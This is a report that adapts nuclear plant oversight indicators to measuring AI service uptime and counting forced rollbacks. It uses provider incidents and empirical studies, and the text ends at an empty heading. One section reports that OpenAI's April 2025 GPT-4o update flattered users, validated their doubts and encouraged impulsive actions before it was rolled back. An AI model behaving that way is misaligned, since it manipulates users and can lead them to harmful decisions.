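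A fixed time is at least easy to check because an inspector can compare two log entries, whereas the quality of a plan is a matter of opinion. The guideline therefore makes operators responsible for documenting when they discovered the condition and when the power change began.

If a known fault suddenly gets worse and forces a rapid response, the power change counts even if operators found the fault more than 72 hours earlier. For a slowly worsening fault, operators are expected to prepare a plan and set a limit at which they will reduce power. If they do so and the fault reaches that limit after more than 72 hours, the plant can exclude the reduction.

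### Did plants wait out the 72 hours?

The NRC worried about this from the start. According to an industry paper included in Spector (2000), *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000*, the NRC feared that a plant might try to keep operating with a problem until the 72 hours had passed. It asked the industry to consider counting every large power change, planned or not, which would have removed the reason to wait, and raising the threshold to compensate.

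The industry worried instead that plants would put off useful preventive maintenance to avoid adding to their count. Counting all power changes could have made that worse, and would also have made reactor types hard to compare. NEI collected data on power changes above 20% from about half the industry for 1996 to 1998. Pressurised-water reactors, which boil water in separate steam generators, averaged 11.6 changes over the three years. Boiling-water reactors, which boil it in the reactor itself, averaged 27.7.

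Many of these power changes were routine. Control-rod adjustments accounted for 36% of the changes at boiling-water reactors, and turbine-valve tests for 26% at pressurised-water reactors. Even after excluding everything NEI considered legitimate routine work, boiling-water reactors averaged about 13.6 changes and pressurised-water reactors about 7.7, so a single threshold for all power changes would have penalised some plants for their design.

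The industry paper found "no firm evidence" that plants were managing the indicator by waiting to reduce power. This is weak reassurance, because the new oversight process had been running nationally for only ten weeks. NEI's data came from years before the process existed, when no plant had a reason to time its reductions around the 72-hour line.

The worry remains plausible but unproven. A better test would be to plot the time between discovery and power reduction for a large number of events. If plants were waiting, there would be unusually few reductions just before 72 hours and a cluster just after. Plants should have these times in their logs, but their quarterly reports give only the number of counted events and the critical hours, so an outsider can't do this test from them. When an indicator has a sharp time limit, reports should include the underlying times as well as the count.

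### Scrams with complications

Most scrams are uneventful. The third indicator counts only those in which something else went wrong. The count covers four quarters and is not divided by hours, and a plant crosses the threshold if it has more than one.

Operators decide whether a scram was complicated by answering a fixed set of questions about the period from the scram until the plant is stable. For a pressurised-water reactor they concern six things:

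- whether two or more control rods failed to go fully in (the reactor's design allows for one stuck rod)
- whether the turbine failed to trip, so that stopping its steam took more than one switch or button
- whether an electrical supply for emergency equipment stayed dead for more than ten minutes
- whether emergency water injection started
- whether the main feedwater supply was unavailable and staff couldn't recover it
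- whether staff needed additional emergency procedures

Boiling-water reactors have a similar list, with a question about pressure control in place of the one about the turbine.

In July 2007, this indicator replaced one that counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal way of removing heat. Operators had trouble applying the earlier indicator's definition. In a six-month trial that began in October 2000, a revised definition picked up two such events that plants should have reported under the existing indicator but had not, according to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002). A zero on that indicator could therefore mean either that no such scram had occurred or that operators had misread the definition.

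In NRC tests on past events, the replacement identified every scram in two sets that the agency already considered significant, wherever the records contained enough information. But the questions didn't end disputes over which scrams were complicated. The NRC and industry decided in 2010 that a disputed scram at Wolf Creek in Kansas was complicated, and in 2011 that one at Robinson in South Carolina was not. Later in 2011 they rewrote the guidance on feedwater.

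### The dispute over manual scrams

Whether manual scrams should count against the plant has divided the industry for decades.

The international indicator that WANO adopted as its first draft covered only automatic scrams. The IAEA defines one rate for automatic scrams and another for all scrams. Its sample reactor has two automatic and four manual scrams in 6,566 critical hours, which gives an automatic rate of 2.1 and a total rate of 6.4 (the IAEA manual prints 6.3). On the NRC's scale, 2.1 would be below the first threshold, while 6.4 would be above the second.

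A scram can also be hard to classify as automatic or manual. In one of the IAEA's examples, operators stop the turbine to keep it from overspeeding, and the reactor then scrams automatically. The IAEA classifies this as a manual scram because the operators made a conscious decision to protect the equipment.

The case for not counting manual scrams is that operators should never hesitate to shut down a reactor. If every manual scram makes the plant look worse, a crew may delay the shutdown while they try to fix the problem. According to the NRC, INPO warned in 1989 that too much emphasis on scrams and forced outages, by the NRC and others, could lead operators to adopt unsafe practices. At that time, the NRC left manual scrams out of its own indicators for this reason. An AI provider could similarly be tempted to delay withdrawing a faulty release if every rollback counted against it.

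The case for counting manual scrams is that the plant has had the same kind of disturbance whether the crew or the automatic system shuts the reactor down. If manual scrams are left out, a crew that sees an automatic scram coming can shut the reactor down first, which may be the right thing to do for safety but also keeps the underlying fault out of the rate.

On 13 March 2000, just before the new oversight process began in April, NEI asked the NRC to stop counting manual scrams. The request came late. In his vote, included in NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), Commissioner Merrifield recalled that a year earlier NEI, NRC staff and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, had all agreed that manual and automatic scrams carried the same risk. He had also asked many plant managers about unintended consequences, and none had raised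 any.

Chairman Meserve thought that both manual and automatic scrams showed a challenge to the safety systems, and he was reluctant to change the indicator just before its introduction. Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic to NEI. He wanted the NRC to focus on what led an operator to scram the reactor, and to take care that counting scrams didn't restrict operators' actions. All five commissioners voted to go ahead with manual scrams included, and the agency began a formal review. NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008) records that NEI, INPO and WANO wrote jointly to the agency about the issue in May.

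### The trial of a replacement

NEI proposed dropping the word "scram" from the indicator's name and counting the conditions that required a rapid shutdown, whether a person or an automatic system carried it out. Its June 2000 draft, which Spector attached to the meeting summary, defined a shutdown as rapid if the reactor became subcritical within 15 minutes of those conditions arising.

The NRC and industry refined the proposal and tried it at 21 reactors for six months from October 2000. Plants reported the same eight scrams under the old and new indicators. NRC staff then reviewed the 92 scrams that American plants had reported in 2000 and found 13, or 14%, that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have made it count six of these, but the working group couldn't find one for the other seven.

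The review of old scrams was much more informative than the trial. If the replacement misses 14% of scrams, it still has about a 30% chance of catching every scram in a sample of eight. The perfect agreement in the trial could therefore have occurred despite a serious gap in the definition.

In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the existing indicator. The replacement missed some scrams, and the NRC concluded that it also did nothing to remove operators' supposed reason for hesitating to shut down a reactor. This seems right, because a quick shutdown would usually add one to the count under either rule. The 15-minute limit in NEI's draft would also have given plants a new threshold to avoid crossing.

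But the trial compared only counts, so it couldn't really test the industry's concern that operators might hesitate. Someone could test it by looking at how close reactors came to their automatic limits before operators scrammed them, and whether crews waited longer at plants near an NRC threshold. Until there is such evidence, publishing automatic and manual scrams separately seems the best compromise. Readers can then see both the total and whether a plant's operators are acting before the automatic system has to.

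### Scram rates over time

Scrams have become far less common since the early 1980s, when INPO's figure was six automatic scrams per reactor per year. In 2000, slightly more than 100 operating reactors had 92 scrams, or about 0.9 each, which is about 85% lower. The true improvement was larger because the 2000 count includes manual scrams. If the reactors were critical for 90% of the year, the 2000 rate was roughly 0.8 scrams per 7,000 critical hours.

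These national figures are too old to describe reactors in 2026, and they use different definitions, so they shouldn't be plotted as a single trend. The NRC publishes reactors' current quarterly results on its website.

Low scram rates make individual plants hard to compare. Suppose every reactor had the same underlying rate of 0.8 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. In a year with that many critical hours, chance alone would give about 45% of them no scrams and 19% two or more. The second group would look much worse than the first even though their underlying rates were the same. The IAEA therefore compares individual units over three years. In this example, that would reduce the share of reactors averaging two or more scrams a year from 19% to about 4%, but it would also take longer to notice that a plant had started to deteriorate.

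## Measuring the availability of an AI service and separating planned work from failure

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that its chat website, claude.ai, had 98.82% uptime over the previous 90 days. It reported 99.36% on 26 August. The monitoring firm Pulsetic put the site's uptime at 95.42% in late May (*OpenAI vs. Claude*) and 94.61% in early June (*Claude vs. OpenAI*). By late November, its figure for Claude was 79.85% (*Claude vs. ChatGPT*). Another tracker, Pingoru, showed an incident open for 51% of June (*Claude.ai Outage History*, 2026).

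| Figure | Period | What counts as downtime | Uptime | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10 June | 90 days | Outages, as Anthropic classifies them | 98.82% | 25 |
| Pulsetic, late May | 90 days | Not stated | 95.42% | 99 |
| Pulsetic, early June | 90 days | Not stated | 94.61% | 116 |
| Pingoru, June | 30 days | Any open incident | 49% | 365 |
| Anthropic, 26 August | 90 days | Outages, as Anthropic classifies them | 99.36% | 14 |
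| Pulsetic, late November | 90 days | Any open incident | 79.85% | 435 |

Anthropic's August figure, which covers all of June, amounts to 14 hours of downtime in three months. Pingoru's figure for June alone is 365 hours.

Most of the difference comes from the counting rules. If any open incident counts as downtime, a fault in one minor feature adds as much downtime as a total shutdown of the same length. In mid-November 2026, for instance, some people couldn't use their Apple accounts to sign in to the Claude iPhone app. Anthropic (2026) kept that incident open for almost 61 hours, or 2.8% of a 90-day period, although it mainly affected new users and they could sign up in other ways.

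Status pages do the opposite and discount partial outages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, set out the formula that OpenAI and similar companies use:

Weighted outage minutes = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

Daily availability = (1 − weighted outage minutes ÷ 1,440) × 100%

If Anthropic used this formula in June and all its outages were partial, its 25 weighted hours would represent 85 actual hours of partial outage. Unweighted uptime would then be 96.1%, much closer to Pulsetic's figures. Reading 98.82% as 25 hours without service is therefore a mistake.

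The weight of 0.3 is a convention, and a partial outage counts the same whether it affects 2% of users or 60%. The formula also favours providers that classify more of their outages as partial. In the records that Chu and colleagues collected up to August 2024, 28 of Claude's 30 outages were partial, and the weighting removed 67% of its outage minutes. For ChatGPT, with 42 partial outages out of 70, it removed 47%.

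A provider that wants an availability figure that others can reproduce has to decide what the figure describes, how much the service could have delivered, which requests count as lost, and how to sort the losses by cause.

### Choosing the reporting unit

Anthropic published uptime only by product, although each product offers several models. On 10 June the figures ranged from 98.82% for claude.ai to 99.92% for its government service. When a fault hit five Claude models at 15:08 UTC on 5 June, a customer's downtime depended on which model its software called. Opus 4.6 recovered in 17 minutes, while Opus 4.5 took 2 hours and 21 minutes.

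Availability can also differ between customer plans. On 7 June, according to OpenAI's *Disruption in service availability for Free and Go users* (2026), people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan had about three hours of disruption. An average over all plans overstates availability on such a day for the affected users and understates it for everyone else. OpenAI (2026) warns on its status page that the percentages combine all plans, models and types of error.

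Company-wide averages hide local failures almost completely. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Of these, 96% affected a single endpoint, an address through which programs reach one deployed model. Suppose one of a provider's 200 equally busy endpoints is down for a day. Customers of that endpoint lose 3.3% of their requests for the month, but the company-wide loss is less than 0.02%.

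It is therefore better for a provider to report on each model than on a whole product, with separate figures for each channel and for any regions or customer plans that have their own capacity. The provider can then combine these into a company figure, weighting each by its expected requests. It shouldn't add up incident counts across products, because one fault may appear in several of them. In the records of Chu and colleagues, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected three services, while 58% of OpenAI's affected only one.

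### Choosing the reference output

For an AI service, four measures could replace a reactor's reference energy generation. One is a count of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process and generate.

| Reference output | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock hours | Outsiders can check it without traffic data | A quiet hour counts as much as a busy one, and partial failures need an arbitrary weight |
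| Expected requests | Shows how many attempts to use the service failed | The provider has to estimate traffic during an outage, and a one-line question counts as much as a long task |
| Tokens | Larger jobs count for more | Nobody knows how long a missing answer would have been, and wordy models look more productive |
| Contracted capacity | Fixed in advance, like rated power | Works only for customers who reserve capacity |

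Measuring downtime in hours probably understates the harm, because AI services tend to fail when usage is high. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays. If a service goes down for two hours while traffic is twice the average, it loses 0.28% of the hours in a 30-day month but 0.56% of the requests.

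Contracted capacity is the closest equivalent to a reactor's rated power. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, businesses buy a fixed number of tokens per minute for one version of a model. One input unit for GPT-5.2 provides 25,000 tokens a minute. Over 30 days, that gives a reference output of 1,080 million tokens. If OpenAI could supply only half of that capacity for a day, the customer would lose 18 million tokens of capacity, whether or not the customer planned to use them.

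For a service open to the public, expected requests is the better choice, but estimating it takes some care. The number of failed requests during an outage is unreliable because some software retries automatically, so one question may appear as five failures, while many people give up and send nothing. A provider can merge the retries in a partial outage, but in a complete one it has to estimate the missing traffic from the same hour in previous weeks.

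That estimate needs a correction for growth. On the Microsoft platform, the number of tokens generated grew by 27% between April and June 2025. If requests grew as fast, an average of the previous four weeks would be about 7% too low. The provider should choose its method before the period starts, because a low estimate makes every outage look smaller.

### Deciding which requests count as lost

Ranganathan and colleagues calculate availability as successful requests divided by valid requests, leaving out problems on the customer's side. A request is valid if it follows the published format and stays within the customer's limits. A model that declines a dangerous request has still responded to it, so the refusal does not reduce availability.

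Servers attach a numerical code to each response. Codes from 500 upwards indicate a server fault, 408 a request that timed out, and 429 too many requests. These codes are a good start, but they miss some failures. In one case on the Microsoft platform, the front end timed out on long requests and returned a 408, but the machines behind it later finished the work and recorded a success, even though the user had received no answer. The provider should therefore count failures as close to the customer as it can, and it should count an answer that breaks off halfway as a failure even if it began with a success code.

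An availability measure needs a time limit for slow answers. A limit on total time would penalise long answers, so it makes more sense to limit the wait for the first token and set a minimum speed after that. On the Microsoft platform, half of all requests got their first token within about 0.1 seconds and three quarters within 0.27 seconds, so a ten-second limit there would catch only serious delays. Models that reason at length before they answer would need a longer limit.

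OpenAI promises some Scale Tier customers a minimum speed, such as more than 50 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, and checks the median speed in each five-minute interval. Almost half the requests in an interval could therefore be too slow without breaking the promise. Counting each slow request separately avoids this problem.

Requests refused for lack of capacity are also lost requests, provided the customer was within its limits. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI recorded an incident in which users saw a message that their chosen model was at capacity. BTW Media pointed out that the customer may then switch to a fallback model, retry, or hold the work for a person to review. In each case, the first request should count as lost for the model that was at capacity. Any request the customer's software then sends to another model should count in that model's figures.

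Sometimes the provider makes the switch itself. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, customers who pay extra for faster processing may have some requests moved to the standard service when it is under strain and their traffic is growing too quickly. The model they asked for still answers, so these requests aren't lost, but the provider should publish the share of requests it downgraded.

Silently substituting a weaker model is worse, because the customer doesn't receive what it ordered and may not find out. A request handled this way should count as lost, unless the customer agreed to let the provider choose the model. The provider can find these cases by comparing the model requested with the model used.

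### How service contracts define downtime

Large providers promise a level of uptime in service level agreements (SLAs), which usually give customers credits if the provider misses the target. These contracts have detailed rules for counting downtime, but those rules mainly serve to settle when the provider owes money.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* defines downtime as an error rate above 5%, measured at Google's servers. A service that failed 4% of its requests all month would therefore have no downtime, even though it would have failed forty times as many requests as a 99.9% target based on request counts would allow.

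Amazon Web Services (AWS) has no such threshold. Under the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers its platform for running AI models, AWS calculates the share of successful requests in each five-minute interval and averages the intervals over a month, separately for each region. Customers can receive credits when the average falls below 99.9%. Only code 500 counts as an error. In Microsoft's study, 41 of the 156 serious incidents (26%) involved a different code, such as a timeout or an overload error, so AWS's rule would not have counted them.

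AWS also treats any interval in which the customer sent no requests as 100% available. If a firm uses the service for eight hours on each of 22 working days and loses five of those hours to an outage, it loses 2.8% of its working time, but the uptime AWS calculates for a 30-day month is 99.3%.

AWS's exclusions are broad. They cover customer mistakes and causes outside AWS's reasonable control, which are similar to the nuclear category of external losses. They also cover underlying software that leads to "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". In a nuclear plant, this would be an equipment failure and count as an unplanned loss. The exclusions do not list maintenance.

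OpenAI commits to 99.9% uptime on two premium services, Scale Tier and the faster processing it sells by the token. The price list in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* includes speed and uptime commitments for GPT-5.6 and earlier models, but only an uptime commitment for the GPT-6 family. Neither service's price list defines downtime, and credits for missed speed targets depend on the customer's agreement.

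Microsoft also promises 99.9% availability for its Azure OpenAI service, according to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises companies on such contracts. The consultancy reports that Microsoft gives no credits for failures of the content filter. If so, customers could lose access to the model because of a fault in a component Microsoft runs and get no credit.

The uptime on Anthropic's status page records past performance and is not a contractual promise. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the uptime of Anthropic's API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called this substandard for business use. A 99.9% target would allow about two hours over the same period.

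None of these contracts would work as a shared indicator, because a provider could meet Google's definition and fail Amazon's with the same service in the same month.

### Sorting losses into planned, unplanned and external

#### Notice and overruns

The nuclear rule's four-week notice period suits a grid dispatcher. A customer of an AI service needs time to warn its own users, postpone work that can wait, and perhaps switch to another model it has already tested. Some small software companies don't count maintenance as downtime if they announce it early enough. Taxwire's *Service Commitment* promises at least 48 hours' notice, and DeliverOps' *Service Level Agreement* (2026) promises at least 72.

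Both periods are rather short. If a company announces on Friday evening that it will do maintenance on Monday evening, it has given 72 hours' notice, but its customers have only one working day to prepare. Seven days' notice would usually include a full working week, whatever day it was given. The seven-day period is a proposal, not an existing standard. To count as planned, the work should also be something the provider could have postponed, as in the nuclear rule.

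A strict minimum notice period could encourage a provider to delay an urgent security repair until it counts as planned. To discourage this, the report could show losses from short-notice repairs on a separate line within unplanned losses. It should also state how much notice the provider gave for each piece of work, so that readers can apply a different minimum.

Announced maintenance rarely appears in public incident records. Chu and colleagues examined 542 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, and only two were labeled as maintenance. Providers can often move requests to other machines during maintenance, so most of it may not affect customers. They may also record some of it under other labels.

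Requests lost after the announced end of maintenance count as an outage extension, as does energy lost when a nuclear plant's planned outage overruns. A provider could hide extensions by announcing more time than the work needs, so it should publish both the announced and the actual times. Only losses that the work causes should count as planned, so losses from an unrelated fault during maintenance are unplanned.

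#### Surges in demand

Nobody expects a 1,000 MW reactor to supply 1,200 MW, but AI customers can easily send more requests than a provider has the hardware to answer. Management has some control over these shortfalls, even in a sudden rush, because it decides how many customers to accept, how much hardware to buy, and when to launch a popular product. Chu and colleagues suggest that a product release and growing demand may explain why Anthropic's availability declined after April 2024. Requests refused for lack of capacity should therefore count as unplanned losses, except for malicious traffic, which isn't valid.

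This rule has a loophole, because an overloaded provider could lower its customers' limits, and requests refused for exceeding the new limits would no longer count as valid. The report should use the limits that applied at the start of the period, unless the provider gave as much notice of the change as it would for maintenance.

Error codes alone can't identify a capacity problem. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* describes a disruption of nearly two hours in which customers of Google's Gemini models received overload errors. Google's preliminary explanation was that a configuration change had broken a safety filter. A report that sorted losses by error code would have wrongly attributed the disruption to high demand.

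#### Failures at a cloud provider

Many AI providers rent computers from another company. When those computers fail, the AI provider can't repair them, which is a reason to call the loss external. But the provider chose the supplier and decided whether to pay for a backup. In its *Service Level Agreement* (2026), flatkey, a small company that passes requests on to AI models, compromises by excluding supplier outages only if it was impossible to switch to another supplier.

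This principle is sensible, but whether a provider can switch depends partly on what it has built. A company that never prepared a backup could claim it had no alternative. Calling all cloud failures external would also be unfair to companies that own their data centres, because they would have to report a network fault as internal while a competitor that rents could leave out the same fault.

For more than 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, Claude's tools for reading Microsoft 365 mail and calendars failed because of a fault at Microsoft. This loss is clearly external, because the tools exist to reach Microsoft's service and no backup could have helped. When claude.ai went down for about three hours on 18 November 2025, Anthropic blamed an outside vendor, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). Whether that outage counts as external depends on what the vendor supplied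 and whether Anthropic could have replaced it.

The public often never learns what caused an outage. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of each other on 3 September 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found that many reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a cause, and Microsoft's incident history had no matching entry. An outage without a stated cause should count as unplanned until the provider shows otherwise.

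The best way to report cloud failures is to publish the unplanned loss both with and without them, as Canada's regulator does for losses caused by warm lake water.

#### Retired models

When a provider retires a model, customers have to adapt their software to a replacement and test it again. This takes much longer than preparing for a few hours of maintenance, so 90 days' notice seems a reasonable minimum. The reporting unit ends on the announced date, and requests to it after that are not valid. If the provider withdraws the model after only 30 days, the requests it would have received in the remaining 60 days are unplanned losses.

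The retired model's results should stay in the provider's past averages. Otherwise a company could improve its record by retiring its least reliable model.

### A worked example

The operator of a hypothetical AI service expects 1,000 million valid requests in a month. The service loses 2 million to announced maintenance and another 1 million when the work overruns. It loses 6 million to faults, 4 million to capacity limits, and 3 million to a failure at an outside cloud company. It answers the remaining 984 million.

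The maintenance is a planned loss and the cloud failure an external one. The overrun, the faults and the capacity refusals make up 11 million unplanned losses, of which all but the overrun are forced. The nuclear formulas then give:

- Unplanned loss: 11 ÷ 1,000 = 1.1%
- Forced loss rate: (6 + 4) ÷ (1,000 − 2 − 1) = 1.0%
- Availability: (1,000 − 2 − 11 − 3) ÷ 1,000 = 98.4%

The next table shows what happens if the provider counts the cloud failure as internal or treats the requests it refused for lack of capacity as invalid.

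| Indicator | As sorted above | Cloud failure counted as internal | Capacity refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned loss | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Forced loss rate | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Availability, ignoring external losses | 98.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Availability | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Reclassifying the cloud failure raises the unplanned loss by more than a quarter but leaves availability unchanged, as in the nuclear example. Leaving out the capacity refusals is more troubling because it removes 4 million requests from both the losses and the reference output, which improves every indicator, including availability. Readers should therefore check how a provider defines a valid request before they look at how it classifies the causes of losses.

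A contract that excluded announced maintenance and outside failures would give an availability of 98.9% for the same month (984 ÷ 995). This figure is legitimate for deciding whether the provider owes its customers credits, but customers still failed to get an answer 1.6% of the time.

### What studies of AI incidents have found

Three groups of researchers have studied failures of AI services in some detail. Chu and colleagues used public status pages, while the other two groups had access to Microsoft's internal records.

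| Study | Sample | Causes | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 542 public incident reports from three providers, up to August 2024 | Not classified | Median of about 1 hour for most services; over 90% within 10 hours |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious incidents on one Microsoft platform, April to June 2025 | Software that runs the models 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% | Median of 6 to 8 hours, depending on the month |
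| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's generative AI services, June 2020 to February 2024 | Infrastructure 27%, configuration 25%, code bugs 22%, customers' mistakes 14%, operating errors 13% | On average about 1.7 times as long as for other cloud services |

The median times in the second row come from *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues on the same incidents. The slowest quarter of incidents took at least 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June.

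These times don't show that Microsoft is slower than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Microsoft researchers selected only serious incidents and timed them from the start of the fault until engineers had dealt with it. Chu and colleagues included minor incidents and usually started timing when the provider announced that it was investigating. In a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints began to rise at about 17:30, but OpenAI's record starts at 17:56. The Apple sign-in fault in November 2026 had lasted almost seven hours before Anthropic posted about it. A shared report should give both the time a fault began and the time the provider announced it.

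Within the largest category in the 156-incident study, timeouts made up about 40% of incidents and exhausted resources 29%. Together they account for roughly two in five of all incidents. A provider that could attribute these failures to demand would therefore remove a large part of its reported unplanned losses.

Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the 156 incidents before customers reported them. Engineers changed code or settings in 28% of cases and added capacity in 10%. In 48% they only watched the service, usually because the problem went away on its own. A report based on repair records could easily omit these brief faults, so the provider should count losses from its request logs.

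*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of Microsoft services over nearly four years. People, rather than monitors, detected 38% of the AI incidents, compared with 14% for other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms for the AI services, 11% against 4%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of the difference. A provider should report preview products separately, because they could distort the figures for its finished ones.

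Chen and colleagues attributed about 86% of the serious incidents to infrastructure, configuration, code or operating errors. Most of these would be internal under the nuclear rules, since Microsoft runs its own cloud. The other 14% came from customers using the service incorrectly, but not all of these are external. In one case a customer's badly built queries overloaded the service's processors, and a provider can reasonably be expected to limit the damage one customer does.

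Neither group published the number of requests lost, and Chen and colleagues gave repair times only in unnamed units because of company policy. Readers therefore cannot calculate an unplanned loss or a forced loss rate for Microsoft's services from these studies.

How often services fail is also hard to establish from public records. Chu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude because its median time between incidents was 2.0 days, against 1.7 for Claude. But Claude had the longer average time, at 4.8 days against 4.0 for ChatGPT. The average is more useful here because it determines how many incidents a customer can expect in a year. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that collects and analyses such records automatically, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with newer data.

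User complaints are another source of data on availability. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the network-testing company Ookla counted days on which an AI app received more than ten times its median number of complaints on the website Downdetector. Four major apps had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. If the median covers the whole period, however, a fast-growing service will pass the limit more easily towards the end because it has more users. Dividing complaints by active users would give a fairer comparison.

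## Counting forced rollbacks and emergency withdrawals of AI systems

Availability figures don't capture quality faults. The forced rollbacks that fix many of them are the closest AI equivalent of scrams, because the provider interrupts normal operation to stop a problem from doing more harm. There is no agreed rule for counting these events, so the rule below is a proposal. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show some of its weak points.

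### A proposed counting rule

A withdrawal counts as a forced rollback if customers were already using the model version, instruction or setting, the provider withdrew it because of how it behaved, and customers then either got the earlier version back or lost the function.

A rollback counts whether or not the provider intended the behaviour that prompted it. Suppose a company makes its model faster and slightly less accurate, finds that customers hate the result and restores the old setting after a few weeks. Those customers got worse answers in the meantime, just as they would have from a bug.

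The rule also sets no time limit for the withdrawal, although a scram is fast by definition. If only withdrawals within a week counted, a provider could keep a bad release out of the figures by leaving it up for eight days. Several withdrawals with the same cause count once in the company's total and once in the separate figures for each affected model or product.

| Borderline event | Forced rollback? | Treatment |
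|---|---|---|
| Staged release stopped early because of a fault | Yes | Separate line if it ran for less than a week and never reached more than 5% of requests |
| System instruction reverted | Yes | Same as a model version, because instructions can change answers just as much |
| Feature switched off | Yes, if the feature was faulty | If the provider was only short of capacity, the refused requests are unplanned losses |
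| Safety filter tightened | No, unless this undoes a recent loosening | The provider lists major filter changes with their dates |
| Bug fixed forward, without reverting | No | Counts as a forced fix, which the provider publishes beside its rollbacks |
| Withdrawal ordered by a government | Separate line | Moves to forced rollbacks if the provider or an outside tester confirms a fault behind the order |
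| Release cancelled before launch | No | No customer used it |

Providers often release a new version to a small share of users first so that they can stop if something goes wrong. Treating the withdrawal of a version that handled 2% of requests like a failure that reached everyone would discourage this practice. The one-week limit keeps a provider from running a doubtful version at 4.9% of requests for months.

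Safety filters need constant adjustment because people keep finding ways around them. If every adjustment counted, routine changes would make up most of the total, and a provider might hesitate to close a gap because doing so would raise its count. But if a provider loosens a filter and restores it a week later because harmful answers got through, the change should count, since the provider has withdrawn a faulty setting.

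Fixing forward means leaving the new version in place and adding a correction. Engineers sometimes must fix forward, for example if the old version had a security hole. But if only rollbacks counted, a provider would have a reason to write a patch even when reverting would help customers sooner. The report should therefore give the number of forced rollbacks, the number of forced fixes, and their total, which is the number of failed releases.

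### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

The best-known rollback of a language model involved GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

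By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from early usage and feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users got it back before paying users (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time.

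OpenAI's prompt change and its withdrawal of the new version count as one forced rollback because they had the same cause. A reader would learn from the count that OpenAI's checks before release had failed once, but not how. OpenAI's own account gives more detail. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company launched the new version anyway.

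### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

In late summer 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some answers from its Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives enough detail to apply the rule to each fault.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout by 18 September. This is a forced fix because Anthropic didn't revert to an earlier version.

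From 25 August, misconfigured servers put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and errors into some code. Anthropic rolled back the configuration eight days later, on 2 September, which counts as a forced rollback.

The last fault also dates from about 25 August. New code for choosing the next word of an answer triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most likely word. Anthropic rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. This counts as one event for the company, but each model's figures should include it.

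The company's total is therefore two forced rollbacks and one forced fix. Counting only rollbacks would omit the routing fault, which lasted longest and affected about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at least once. This percentage is higher than the 16% because it covers users over the whole period, while the 16% covers requests in a single hour. A report should include both measures for each channel. On Amazon's platform, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%.

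Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

Anyone counting faults from public notices could easily count the same one twice. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions a notice about faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which would fit the stray-character fault that affected those models from 25 to 28 August. A later status entry, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), lists two faults, and the full account lists three. Adding these together would give six faults, twice the likely number, so each event needs an identifier that stays the same in every notice.

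### xAI's Grok reversals, 2025

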